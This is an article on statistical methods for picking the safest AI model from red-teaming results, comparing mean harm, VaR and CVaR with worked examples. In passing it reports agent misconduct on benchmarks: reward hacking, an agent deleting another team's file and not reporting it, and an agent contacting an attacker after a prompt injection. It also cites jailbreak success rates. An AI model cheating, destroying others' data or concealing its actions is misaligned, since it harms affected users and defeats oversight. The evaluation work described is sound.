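# Choosing the safest of several AI models by tail risk under a limited red-teaming budget

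## Choosing among AI models when serious failures are rare

Red-teaming is attacking an AI model to find out what harm it can do. The attacker, a person or a program, might try to get instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot, or give an AI agent a task in which it could cheat or destroy somebody's files. A person or another program then scores the result. Developers red-team their own models before release, and independent testers and business customers red-team models made by others.

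An evaluator often has to choose one model from several. A hospital, for example, may have five candidates for an assistant that talks to patients and want the one whose worst failures do the least damage. In general, an evaluator has K candidate models and enough money or expert time for N tests. Each test is one red-team episode on one candidate and produces one harm score. After N tests, the evaluator picks one model. The evaluator must decide how to divide the tests among the candidates and which summary of the scores to base the choice on.

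Choosing the safest model is hard because the failures that matter most are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. An output with a one in ten million chance per query would appear about a hundred times in a billion queries, but a few thousand ordinary test queries would almost certainly miss it. Attacks raise the failure rate, which is one reason to red-team, but most attacks on a well-defended model still produce no failure.

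### What current comparisons count

Most published comparisons count failures. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Only 21 report harm scores. The best-known results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are also failure rates. The security startup launched this public record of safety tests in December 2026, and it covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. For chemical and biological misuse, it reports the chance that an attacker breaks a model's safeguards within one attempt, which is 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, it reports cheating in 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs and 8.0%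 of Gemini 4 Neon's.

A rate of this kind doesn't show how bad each failure was. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking benchmark that runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This counts as one cheating run, as would a run in which an agent took a shortcut that harmed nobody.

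A failure rate is enough to compare models when all the failures on a benchmark are about equally bad, and anyone can understand it. It misleads when the models fail in different ways. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of both a model's propensity to cause harm and the severity of that harm, and a failure rate captures only the propensity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably. Two of the four broke for under 300 dollars each. But this cost is also a poor guide to how much damage an attacker could do after breaking the safeguards.

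### Three models, and three ways to rank them

Suppose that harm severity, X, runs from 0 for no harm to 100 for the worst harm on the scale. Suppose also that we know exactly how often each of three candidate models produces each score, although no real evaluator could know this. Any tests not listed in the first row of the table score 0.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful results | 10 in 5% of tests | 100 in 0.2% of tests | 30 in 1%, 100 in 0.05% |
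| Failure rate | 5% | 0.2% | 1.05% |
| Mean harm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| VaR at q = 1% | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| CVaR at q = 1% | 10 | 20 | 33.5 |

Model A causes mild harm fairly often. Model B almost never fails, but its failures are as severe as the harm scale allows. Someone who ran 300 tests on Model B would more likely than not see no harm.

Mean harm is the average severity over all tests, including harmless ones. For Model A, it is 5% of 10, or 0.5. For Model B, it is 0.2% of 100, or 0.2. For Model C, it is 0.35, with 0.3 from moderate failures and 0.05 from severe ones. From safest to least safe, the order is B, C, A, the same as the order by failure rate.

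The other two measures depend only on the bad end of the distribution. Both use a tail fraction q, the share of worst outcomes that counts as the tail, which is 1% in this example. (Most papers give the level as 1 − q, so a "99% CVaR" is a CVaR at q = 1%.) Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the severity at which the tail begins, or more exactly, the smallest severity that no more than a fraction q of tests exceed. Only 0.2% of tests on Model B score above 0, so its VaR is 0. On Model A, 5% of tests score above 0 and none above 10, so the VaR is 10. On Model C, 1.05% of tests score above 0, just over the 1% limit, and the VaR is 30.

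So B is again the safest by VaR. Its VaR would be the same if its rare failures scored 1 instead of 100, because VaR is the score at which the tail starts and doesn't depend on how high the scores go beyond that point. Any candidate that fails in less than a fraction q of tests therefore gets a perfect score, however severe its failures are, which is a serious defect for an evaluator who worries about the worst failures.

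Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average severity within the worst fraction q of outcomes. The worst 1% of tests on Model B consists of the 0.2% that score 100 and another 0.8% that score 0, for an average of 20. On Model A, 5% of tests score 10, so the worst 1% all score 10 and the average is 10. The worst 1% on Model C consists of the 0.05% that score 100 and another 0.95% that score 30, for an average of 33.5. Model A is therefore the safest of the three by CVaR.

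Whether to pick A depends on what the evaluator wants to avoid. Over 10,000 tests, Model A would cause 5,000 points of harm through 500 small failures, and Model B would cause 2,000 points through 20 very large ones. An evaluator who considers one failure at 100 no worse than ten failures at 10 should go by the mean and pick B. CVaR suits an evaluator who considers the single large failure worse, for example because a failure at 100 is a death or a working weapon and nobody can undo it. Changing the tail fraction q can also change which model ranks as safer by CVaR.

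### The formula, and a trap in the simpler version

The usual formula for CVaR looks unlike the description above, but it gives the same number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(X) = \min_{v}\left[\,v + \frac{E(X-v)_+}{q}\,\right]$$

Here (X − v)₊ is the amount by which a score exceeds a threshold v, or zero if it doesn't, and E is the average over all tests. For each threshold, the formula divides the average excess by q and adds the threshold. The CVaR is the lowest total over all thresholds. For Model C, a threshold of 0 gives 0.35 / 0.01 = 35. Only the severe failures exceed a threshold of 30, by 70 in 0.05% of tests, so the total is 30 + 0.035 / 0.01 = 33.5. A threshold of 100 gives 100. The minimum is at 30, which is the VaR. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022) note in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* that the VaR always gives the minimum.

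CVaR equals the average of all scores at or above the VaR when severity varies continuously, so that no single score takes up a noticeable share of the tests. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) states this condition and gives a definition that also works without it. Red-team scores are likely to break the condition, because most tests score exactly 0 and the rest cluster on a few round numbers. CVaR is therefore defined here as a minimum instead of the simple average. For example, every test on Model B scores at or above its VaR of 0, so the simple average is 0.2, a hundredth of the true CVaR.

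A common way to estimate CVaR from data errs in the other direction and can give values that are too high. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) adds up all the scores at or above the estimated VaR and divides by q times the number of tests. This method is sound for continuous distributions, which the paper assumes. With enough tests on Model A, however, the sum would include the whole 5% of tests that score 10, while the divisor would allow for only 1%. The estimate would settle near 50, even though the model never scores above 10. The same calculation gives 20 for Model B and 35 for Model C, so an evaluator who used the estimator without checking its assumption would pick Model B and believe it had the lowest CVaR. The minimum formula avoids this problem, and it can be applied directly to a list of test scores by using the average over the tests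 actually run in place of the average over all possible tests.

### Why CVaR is coherent and VaR is not

Finance, where both measures are standard, generally prefers CVaR, and the reason that writers give most often is that CVaR is "coherent". The word has a technical meaning here. A coherent risk measure has four properties, which Tan and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Artzner and co-authors:

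- *Monotonicity.* If one candidate's harm is at least as great as another's in every case, its risk is at least as great.
- *Translation invariance.* Adding 5 to every severity score adds 5 to the risk.
- *Positive homogeneity.* Doubling every score doubles the risk.
- *Sub-additivity.* The risk of two sources of harm together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth. Suppose an evaluator adds up the harm from six independent tests of Model B. Each test alone has a VaR of 0 at q = 1%. The chance that at least one of the six fails is about 1.19%, which is more than 1%, so the VaR of the total is 100, even though the individual VaRs sum to 0. With five tests, the chance is just under 1% and the VaR of the total would still be 0. An evaluator using VaR can therefore judge each part of a system safe when the whole is dangerous,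 and the verdict depends on what the evaluator happened to count as one test.

CVaR cannot do this. Agrawal and colleagues give an equivalent definition of CVaR as the highest average over any selection of a fraction q of the outcomes. The CVaR of a total must use the same selection for every part, while separate CVaRs can use the worst selection for each part, so their sum is always at least as large as the CVaR of the total. In the bundle of six, the separate CVaRs sum to 120 and the CVaR of the total is about 100.6.

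How much VaR's sub-additivity failure matters for choosing a model is debatable, because an evaluator who compares single tests and never adds them up will not encounter it directly. The more practical objection, which does not depend on the definition of coherence, is that VaR does not measure how severe the outcomes beyond its threshold are.

### The same reversal in real models

The three models are invented, with numbers chosen to illustrate the point, but *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares real ones. It tests eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judge each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliability, and the paper combines their judgments into a risk score with no upper limit. It then ranks the models by CVaR at q = 5%, so each model's rank depends on its worst 45 or so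 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50), so switching from the mean to CVaR changes the choice from Claude to Gemini.

That reversal is small, and it is the only one in their results. The other nine models rank in the same order on both measures, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the safest to Llama 3.1 405B as the least safe. Abhishek and colleagues warn that some near neighbours are statistically indistinguishable, and they recommend sorting models into risk tiers rather than ranking them strictly. Their data therefore support the claim that mean and tail can disagree, but give no sign that they often do. One plausible reason is that these prompts drew measurable harm from most models fairly regularly, in which case a model with a bad average tends to have a bad tail too. Models A and B rank differently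 on the two measures because one fails often but mildly, while the other fails rarely but badly. It is hard to tell how common such pairs are among heavily defended models while most comparisons report only rates.

### The vocabulary of bandits

So far we have assumed that the frequencies are known. In practice the evaluator has to learn them from tests, and can decide after each result which candidate to test next. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1930s. It is called the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Here each candidate model is an *arm*, and each test is a *pull*.

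Much of the bandit literature deals with problems where results during testing matter, as they do for a doctor treating patients in a trial. In a contained red-team test, a harmful answer hurts nobody, so only the final choice matters. This version of the problem is called *best-arm identification*, and the task is to decide which arm to try next so as to find the best one with few tests or few errors. Prashanth and colleagues define the best arm as the one with the lowest CVaR.

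The *gap*, written Δ, is the difference in risk between a candidate and the best candidate. Model B has a gap of 10 and Model C has a gap of 23.5, measured by CVaR at q = 1%. Other things equal, a smaller gap takes more tests to detect, so more of the tests should go to telling A from B than to ruling out C.

The problem comes in two forms. With a *fixed budget*, the evaluator sets the total number of tests N in advance and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong choice. A team with a contract for 2,000 tests is in this position. With *fixed confidence*, the evaluator sets the permitted error probability δ in advance, say 5%, and tries to stop after as few tests as possible. A regulator who must not be wrong more than one time in twenty, and can pay for more tests if necessary, is closer to this form. Prashanth and colleagues treat the fixed-budget form, and Agrawal and colleagues treat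 the fixed-confidence form.

None of these bandit papers is about testing AI models, so applying their results to red-teaming is an inference. That inference depends most on the assumption that tests of a candidate are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every test draws from the same distribution of severities and no result affects the next. Agrawal and colleagues note that this may hold only approximately in practice. A red-teamer who learns from one attack how to make the next more severe violates both conditions.

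## Deciding what one test measures and how harm is scored

The evaluator first chooses what to count as one test. If every attack is a separate test, a red-teamer who learns from each attack breaks the i.i.d. assumption. The tests can still be independent if the evaluator instead counts a whole series of attacks as one test and starts each series from scratch, because the learning then happens within a test. This choice also changes the distribution of harm scores and sometimes which model looks safest.

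### One output, one query, one session or one task

In the smallest possible test, the evaluator sends one query and scores one answer. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 99 times and comply the hundredth time. The evaluator can therefore also send the same query many times and treat this as one test, using the average or worst score. If attackers adapt to the model's replies, it makes more sense to treat a whole session as the test and score the worst harm the attacker reached. For an AI agent, the natural test is a complete task, which may involve dozens of actions.

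A test that allows more attempts is more likely to record a successful attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They also sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. Their strictest evaluator counted no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it counted at least one success for half of the requests.

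Published success rates often hide this difference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Other researchers count a prompt as successful only if it works repeatedly, so more tries can lower the rate. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), the success rate can drop sharply as the number of repeat evaluations rises from 1 to 10, because prompts that worked once by luck no longer count.

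The order of the models can change too. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to several small open models. When the models answered each query once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries. When they answered each query 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%.

Testing over several rounds can also change which of two models looks safer. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested nine language models on 989 prompts about financial misconduct. When a prompt didn't succeed, an attacking model could rework it over up to five rounds. Single prompts succeeded less often against Nemotron-3-Nano-30B than against Qwen3-30B (53.3% against 59.4%), but by the fifth round attacks had succeeded more often against Nemotron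 (95.9% against 80.1%).

Some harms from agents come from a combination of actions, so an evaluator has to score the whole task to record them. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades each task by the worst thing the agent did, on a scale from L0 (no harm) to L6. L6 is for a chain of increasingly severe harmful actions, such as sending private content to an outsider and then deleting the record of sending it. An evaluator who scored each action separately would record two lesser harms.

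The best unit to test is usually the one in which harm would occur when the model is used. For the hospital's assistant that is probably a whole conversation with a patient, and for a public chatbot it is a session in which the attacker can retry many times. Every candidate should get the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule. Larger units use up the budget faster. A budget for 10,000 outputs covers 10,000 tests of one output each or 100 tests of 100 outputs each, and with only 100 tests, the worst 1% is a single test.

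### What "the worst 1%" refers to

Every output results from two random draws. The evaluator samples a query, and the model then samples an output for that query. Angell and colleagues observe that safety evaluations mostly explore the distribution of queries and take only one or a few outputs per query. "The worst 1%" can mean the worst 1% of all outputs, of queries, or of the outputs to one particular query.

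Suppose two models each score 100 on 0.1% of outputs and 0 on the rest. In the "scattered" model, every query has a 0.1% chance of producing an output that scores 100. In the "concentrated" model, one query in a thousand always produces such an output, and the others never do.

| One test, with a new query each time | CVaR at q = 1%, scattered | CVaR at q = 1%, concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 10 | 10 |
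| Average over very many outputs | 0.1 | 10 |
| Worst of 100 outputs | 100 | 10 |

The two models tie when the evaluator scores single outputs. If the evaluator averages over each query's outputs, every query to the scattered model scores 0.1, and that model looks much safer. If the evaluator takes the worst of 100 outputs, about 9.5% of queries to the scattered model score 100. That share is larger than the tail, so the concentrated model looks safer. In general, compared with scoring single outputs, averaging over a query's outputs never raises the CVaR, and taking the worst one never lowers it.

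Which model is safer depends on the attack. The scattered model is worse against an attacker who simply keeps asking, but the concentrated model is worse if attackers find the query that always works and share it.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. So the failures must be partly concentrated, with some cases where nearly every attack fails. An evaluator can detect this by reporting both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of cases with at least one success. According to VentureBeat,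 Anthropic published both figures for Claude Opus 4.8, based on ten attempts by professional red-teamers in each of 129 web environments.

The tail also depends on which queries the evaluator includes. If an evaluator doubles a test set by adding queries that no model fails, the worst 1% of the new results is the worst 2% of the old ones. Some published test sets contain many such queries. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy, and found only one where a helpful answer would clearly break it. They recommend that evaluators state the distribution of attack goals. A tail fraction means little unless the evaluator gives both that distribution and the unit, as in "the worst 1% of ten-attempt sessions, with goals drawn evenly from these twelve categories".

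### What counts as harm

Wan and colleagues found that 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed give no definition of harm and only five develop their own. Most of the others take a definition from earlier work or leave it to the scoring model. They also applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. For one evaluator that scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. One evaluator rated Llama-3 safer and another rated Llama-2 safer, while a human annotator saw little difference.

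Some of this is judge error, but some of the evaluators were measuring different things. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance (whether the model did what the attacker asked) from harmful consequence (whether the output could hurt anyone). For example, a joke article can comply with a request for fake news without deceiving anyone. CVaR requires a measure of consequence, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately from compliance.

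In one case from Owiredu-Ashley's experiments, a narrow definition of attack success missed real harm. Removing an agent's email tool cut the measured attack success rate from 40% to 0%. In one of the 55 tasks, however, the agent contacted the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded a successful defence.

### How the numbers can decide the ranking

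Severity scales usually consist of a few ordered labels, such as low, medium and high. Such a scale is *ordinal*, meaning it gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, a paper on psychological measurement, cites the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch others but doesn't measure how much harder one is than another. CVaR is an average, so someone has to decide how far apart the labels are before it can be calculated.

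Suppose failures come in levels 1, 2 and 3, with 0 for no harm. Model D fails at level 2 in 1% of tests. Model E fails at level 3 in 0.5% of tests and at level 1 in another 0.5%. At q = 1%, the tail is the worst 1% of each model's tests, which are exactly its failures. D's CVaR is therefore the score for level 2, and E's is the average of the scores for levels 1 and 3.

| Scores for levels 1, 2 and 3 | CVaR of D | CVaR of E | Safer model |
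|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 10, 100 | 10 | 50.5 | D |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2 | E |

All three scales put the levels in the same order, and the test results are identical. D is safer whenever the step from level 2 to 3 is larger than the step from level 1 to 2. Mean harm has the same weakness because it is also an average. Running more tests doesn't help. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes such inversions to treating ordinal scores as true distances, a modelling error that more data cannot fix.

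Researchers often space the levels evenly without giving a reason. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a harm scale where 25 is a minor inconvenience or an easily reversed mistake and 100 is irreversible damage, such as permanent data loss. If an evaluator averaged these scores, four easily reversed mistakes would count as much as one permanent data loss, a weighting few people would accept.

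Judges' ratings don't establish the spacing between labels. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends a statistical model that corrects for strict and lenient judges and doesn't assume equal steps between labels, but the steps it estimates describe how judges use the labels, not how much worse one outcome is than another. Agreement among judges doesn't establish the spacing either, since *Rating the Raters* (2026) found high agreement among AI judges even on some scales whose steps were out of order.

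Dimino and colleagues built severity into a single number, the Risk-Adjusted Harm Score. Three AI judges assess each answer, and with the paper's settings the score for one answer is

$$0.5\,p_{\text{safe}} - 0.5\,p_{\text{harm}}\,w\,(1 - 0.2\,d) - 0.1\,H$$

where p_safe is the share of judges who consider the answer a safe alternative, p_harm is the share who consider it harmful, and w is the severity (1/3 for low, 2/3 for medium, 1 for high). The share who notice a disclaimer is d, and H measures disagreement among the judges. The model's score is the average over all prompts, and higher is safer.

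Ranking models by this score sometimes reverses their order by failure rate. On single prompts, Qwen3-8B fails less often than Qwen3-32B (86.7% against 88.5%) but has the worse score (−0.324 against −0.309). The smaller model's failures may be more severe, but the difference in scores is small and could also come from disclaimers, disagreement among judges or the number of safe alternatives.

The score is also a poor measure of tail risk because good answers offset bad ones. A severe disclosure that all three judges recognise scores −0.5 and a safe alternative scores +0.5, so the pair averages 0, the same as two plain refusals. To calculate CVaR, an evaluator should keep the severity labels, score every harmless answer as 0 and drop the rest of the scoring scheme.

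### Comparisons that don't depend on the numbers

VaR avoids the spacing problem. To find it, the evaluator sorts the results from worst to best and takes the score at one position, which is the eleventh-worst for 1,000 tests and q = 1%. Stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order leaves the same test in that position, so the same model still has the worse VaR. *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits* (Szorenyi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2015) uses this property to choose among arms with ordinal outcomes, such as patients' reports of mild, moderate or severe pain.

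For D and E, VaR at q = 1% is 0 on every scale, because exactly 1% of tests score above 0. At q = 0.9%, it is level 2 for D and level 1 for E, so E is safer whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. At q = 0.4%, it is level 2 for D and level 3 for E, so D is safer. Szorenyi and colleagues warn that the best arm can be hard or impossible to identify when the probabilities fall at the edge of the tail, as they do here, so their algorithm allows a small error in the tail fraction. VaR also doesn't reflect how high the scores are beyond its one position.

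CVaR also gives the same order on every scale if one model's results are at least as bad as the other's at every position in the tail. D and E don't meet this condition, since E has the worse results in the first half of the tail and D in the second. Owiredu-Ashley's data include a case that does meet the condition. Spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection, lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%. The five worst of 50 tasks were at levels 6, 4, 4, 4 and 4 without the defence and at 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4 with it. So the measured CVaR at q = 10% is higher with the defence on any scale that separates these levels. But the difference comes from only two tasks and could easily be due to chance.

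### Choosing a scale before testing

The evaluator should define the levels by their consequences. Owiredu-Ashley asks whether the agent's action was reversible, whether it affected anyone else and whether it gave someone new access. The evaluator can then find the spacing between levels by asking the people responsible for the decision to compare combinations of failures. For D and E, they would judge whether two failures at level 2 are better or worse than one at level 1 and one at level 3. A hospital's doctors can probably judge that more easily than whether a level 3 failure deserves a score of 3 or 100.

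All of this should be decided in writing before the first test. Anyone who sets the numbers after seeing the results can determine which model wins, perhaps without meaning to. Keeping the original labels also helps, because other people can then apply their own numbers.

After testing, the evaluator should recalculate the CVaRs under several reasonable scales, such as one with equal steps, one where each level is twice as bad as the one below, and one where each level is ten times as bad. Steep scales need particular care because the result depends on very few tests. On the 1, 10, 100 scale, nearly all of E's CVaR comes from failures that occur about five times in 1,000 tests. The exact numbers matter little if the same candidate wins on every scale. Otherwise, the people responsible for the decision have to say which scale reflects how they weigh the harms.

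## Choosing the risk measure and how far into the tail to look

After deciding what counts as a test and how to score harm, the evaluator still has to choose a risk measure to rank the models by and, for a tail measure, a tail fraction q. Often neither choice affects which model ranks safest. Whether either does depends mainly on how the models' failure rates compare with q.

### When CVaR and mean harm give the same ranking

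Suppose a candidate causes harm in no more than a fraction q of tests. Its worst fraction q then contains every harmful test, plus enough harmless ones to fill the tail. All of its harm lies in the tail, so averaging over the tail means dividing the same total by a smaller number of tests:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(X) = \frac{E(X)}{q} \quad \text{if } P(X > 0) \le q$$

The minimum formula for CVaR gives the same result, because the VaR is 0 here and setting the threshold v to 0 leaves E(X)/q.

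If every candidate meets the condition, each one's CVaR is its mean divided by the same q, so CVaR ranks the candidates in the same order as the mean. At q = 5%, Models A, B and C all meet it, since they fail in 5%, 0.2% and 1.05% of tests. Their CVaRs are 10, 4 and 7, which are 20 times their means of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.35. An evaluator who chose q = 5% to focus on the worst failures would still pick Model B, the model with the lowest mean.

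With smaller tail fractions, the order changes three times.

| q | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 65 | A, C, B |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 33.5 | A, B, C |
| 3% | 10 | 6.7 | 11.7 | B, A, C |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 7 | B, C, A |
| 100% (the mean) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | B, C, A |

If a candidate fails in more than a fraction q of tests, some of its harm falls outside the tail, and its CVaR is lower than its mean divided by q. At q = 1%, Model A's mean divided by q is 50, but its CVaR is only 10 because four fifths of its harm is outside the worst 1%. A candidate with a worse mean can therefore beat another on CVaR only if it fails in more than a fraction q of tests. Anyone who plans to rank by CVaR should be comfortable with Model A winning at q = 1% partly because it fails so often that most of its failures don't count.

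### Yes-or-no scores and one-parameter families

Severity also has to vary for CVaR to add anything to the mean. If each test scores 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and harm has probability p, the mean is p and the CVaR is min(1, p/q). Candidates with p below q then rank in the same order as their means, and those with p at or above q all tie at 1.

Such ties would be common on current benchmarks. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, reports failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. At q = 5%, Claude Fable 5 would have a CVaR of 0.46, while GPT-5.4 would tie at 1 with Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2, which fail far less often. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents act in risky situations, the rates of unsafe action run from 16.9% to 52.0%, so all 20 models would tie. An evaluator with only yes-or-no results should compare the rates directly.

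Mean and CVaR also agree in a more general case. In a *one-parameter exponential family*, a single number θ distinguishes one candidate's scores from another's. The probability of a score x is proportional to

$$h(x)\,e^{\theta x}$$

where h is the same for every candidate. Raising θ makes high scores more likely at the expense of low ones. Agrawal and colleagues observe that VaR then rises with θ at every tail fraction. CVaR is the average of the VaRs across the tail, so it rises too, as does the mean, and the candidate with the lowest mean also has the lowest CVaR. Yes-or-no scores are one such family, with the ties as a complication. Poisson counts and normal distributions with a fixed spread are others.

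Severity scores from red-teaming are unlikely to fit the one-parameter family. How often a model fails and how bad its failures are can vary independently, and one parameter can't capture that. The family also requires all models to have the same possible scores, but Model A never scores 100 and Model B never scores 10.

A tail measure can therefore change the choice only if at least one candidate causes harm in more than a fraction q of tests and the severities vary, and even then it may not.

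### The case for mean harm

If the scores reflect real consequences, a model's expected total harm is its mean harm per use multiplied by the number of uses, so minimizing the mean minimizes the total. Choosing Model A over Model B makes the expected total harm two and a half times as large, and the people who suffer the extra harm could fairly ask for a justification.

The mean already gives severe failures more weight, since a failure scored 100 counts ten times as much as one scored 10. The people responsible should set the scale by comparing combinations of failures. If they do, the scores already reflect how many small failures are as bad as one large one. Someone who thinks a death is worse than ten failures scored 10 can score it above 100. Using CVaR as well adds a second penalty for severity that nobody has justified.

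The mean can be the right measure even for someone who cares only about bad overall outcomes. Suppose the evaluator fears the worst 1% of possible totals after 10,000 independent uses. That worst 1% averages about 5,600 points for Model A and 3,300 for Model B. Model B is therefore safer by the CVaR of the total, although its CVaR for a single use is twice as high. With this many uses, chance largely evens out and the total stays fairly close to its mean, and popular models have far more than 10,000 uses.

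Some evaluations already weight harm in this way. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, classifies harmful advice and failures to give necessary advice as mild, moderate or severe, and its main score gives the severe ones more weight. An average of general quality, however, can hide bad answers behind good ones. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that clinically meaningful failures remained fairly common even among models with positive mean ratings from clinicians. Mean harm doesn't have this problem, because a good answer scores 0 and can't offset a harmful one.

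### The case for CVaR

The argument for the mean depends on failures occurring in use about as often as in testing. Red-teaming gives little reason to expect that, because the testers chose the attacks and real attackers will concentrate on whatever works.

Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, describe CVaR as the highest mean that someone could produce by changing the frequencies of the outcomes, if no outcome may become more than 1/q times as common. At q = 1%, an attacker can make any outcome up to 100 times as common as it was in testing. Model B's failures could rise from 0.2% to 20% of uses, which gives a CVaR of 20. Model A's failures could rise to 100% of uses, but they score only 10 each, so its CVaR is 10. An evaluator who expects attackers to find and share a model's weaknesses has good reason to prefer A.

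Failures may also happen together. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and once someone publishes a working attack, thousands of people can use it on the same day. In the extreme case, either all 10,000 uses fail or none do. The CVaR of the total is then 10,000 times the CVaR of one use, which is 100,000 for Model A and 200,000 for Model B, and the large number of uses no longer helps B.

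Some harms also can't be added together as the mean requires. A hospital can correct and apologise for many small mistakes, but a single death might end the programme. A severity scale with a maximum may understate such cases, because it gives one death and a hundred deaths the same top score. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, add that most language model output is normal, so an average over all of it may not reflect harm that appears only in the tail.

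Other industries with rare disasters also set separate limits for the worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. It also defines safety partly by whether the worst harm stays within acceptable bounds.

The disagreement over whether to use the mean or CVaR is mostly about facts. The mean is the better measure if the test frequencies are realistic, failures are independent and the scale reflects how bad each outcome is. An evaluator choosing an assistant for trained staff on an internal network could reasonably make all three assumptions. For a public model that skilled attackers will target, the first two are weak and the argument for CVaR is stronger. But CVaR protects only against outcomes that the tests found, because an outcome that never occurred in testing has a frequency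 of zero, and multiplying it by 100 still gives zero.

### Four alternatives

Chen and colleagues describe the mean, VaR and CVaR as weighted averages of quantiles, which are the scores at each position when the results are sorted. The mean weights every position equally, CVaR weights the positions in the tail equally and ignores the rest, and VaR puts all the weight on a single position. The table adds two other measures for Models A, B and C, all at q = 1%.

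| Measure | A | B | C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | B, C, A |
| VaR | 10 | 0 | 30 | B, A, C |
| CVaR | 10 | 20 | 33.5 | A, B, C |
| Mean harm, with harm in the tail counted five times | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.69 | A, B, C |
| Entropic value-at-risk | 10 | 82 | 69 | A, C, B |

Besides not depending on the spacing of the harm scale, **VaR** has one other advantage, which matters only when scores have no upper limit. Agrawal and colleagues show that without such a limit or some other restriction on the scores, no procedure can reliably find the lowest-CVaR arm with a finite expected number of tests, because an outcome too rare to appear in the data could be severe enough to change the answer. VaR doesn't have this problem, and neither does CVaR on a harm scale that stops at 100. Reporting several VaRs makes up for some of what a single one leaves out.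 *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports seven quantiles of harm over 700 harmful prompts, up to the 99th percentile, which gives a fair picture of the distribution except for the few prompts with the highest harm scores.

**A weighted sum of mean and CVaR** can distinguish between models that have the same CVaR but different means. At q = 1%, for example, CVaR is 10 both for a model that scores 10 in 5% of tests and for one that scores 10 in half of them, although the second is clearly worse. Agrawal and colleagues extend their method to such a sum. The weights need to be chosen carefully because CVaR is usually much larger than the mean. With weights that sum to 1, Model B would rank as safer than Model A only if the mean had more than 97% of the weight.

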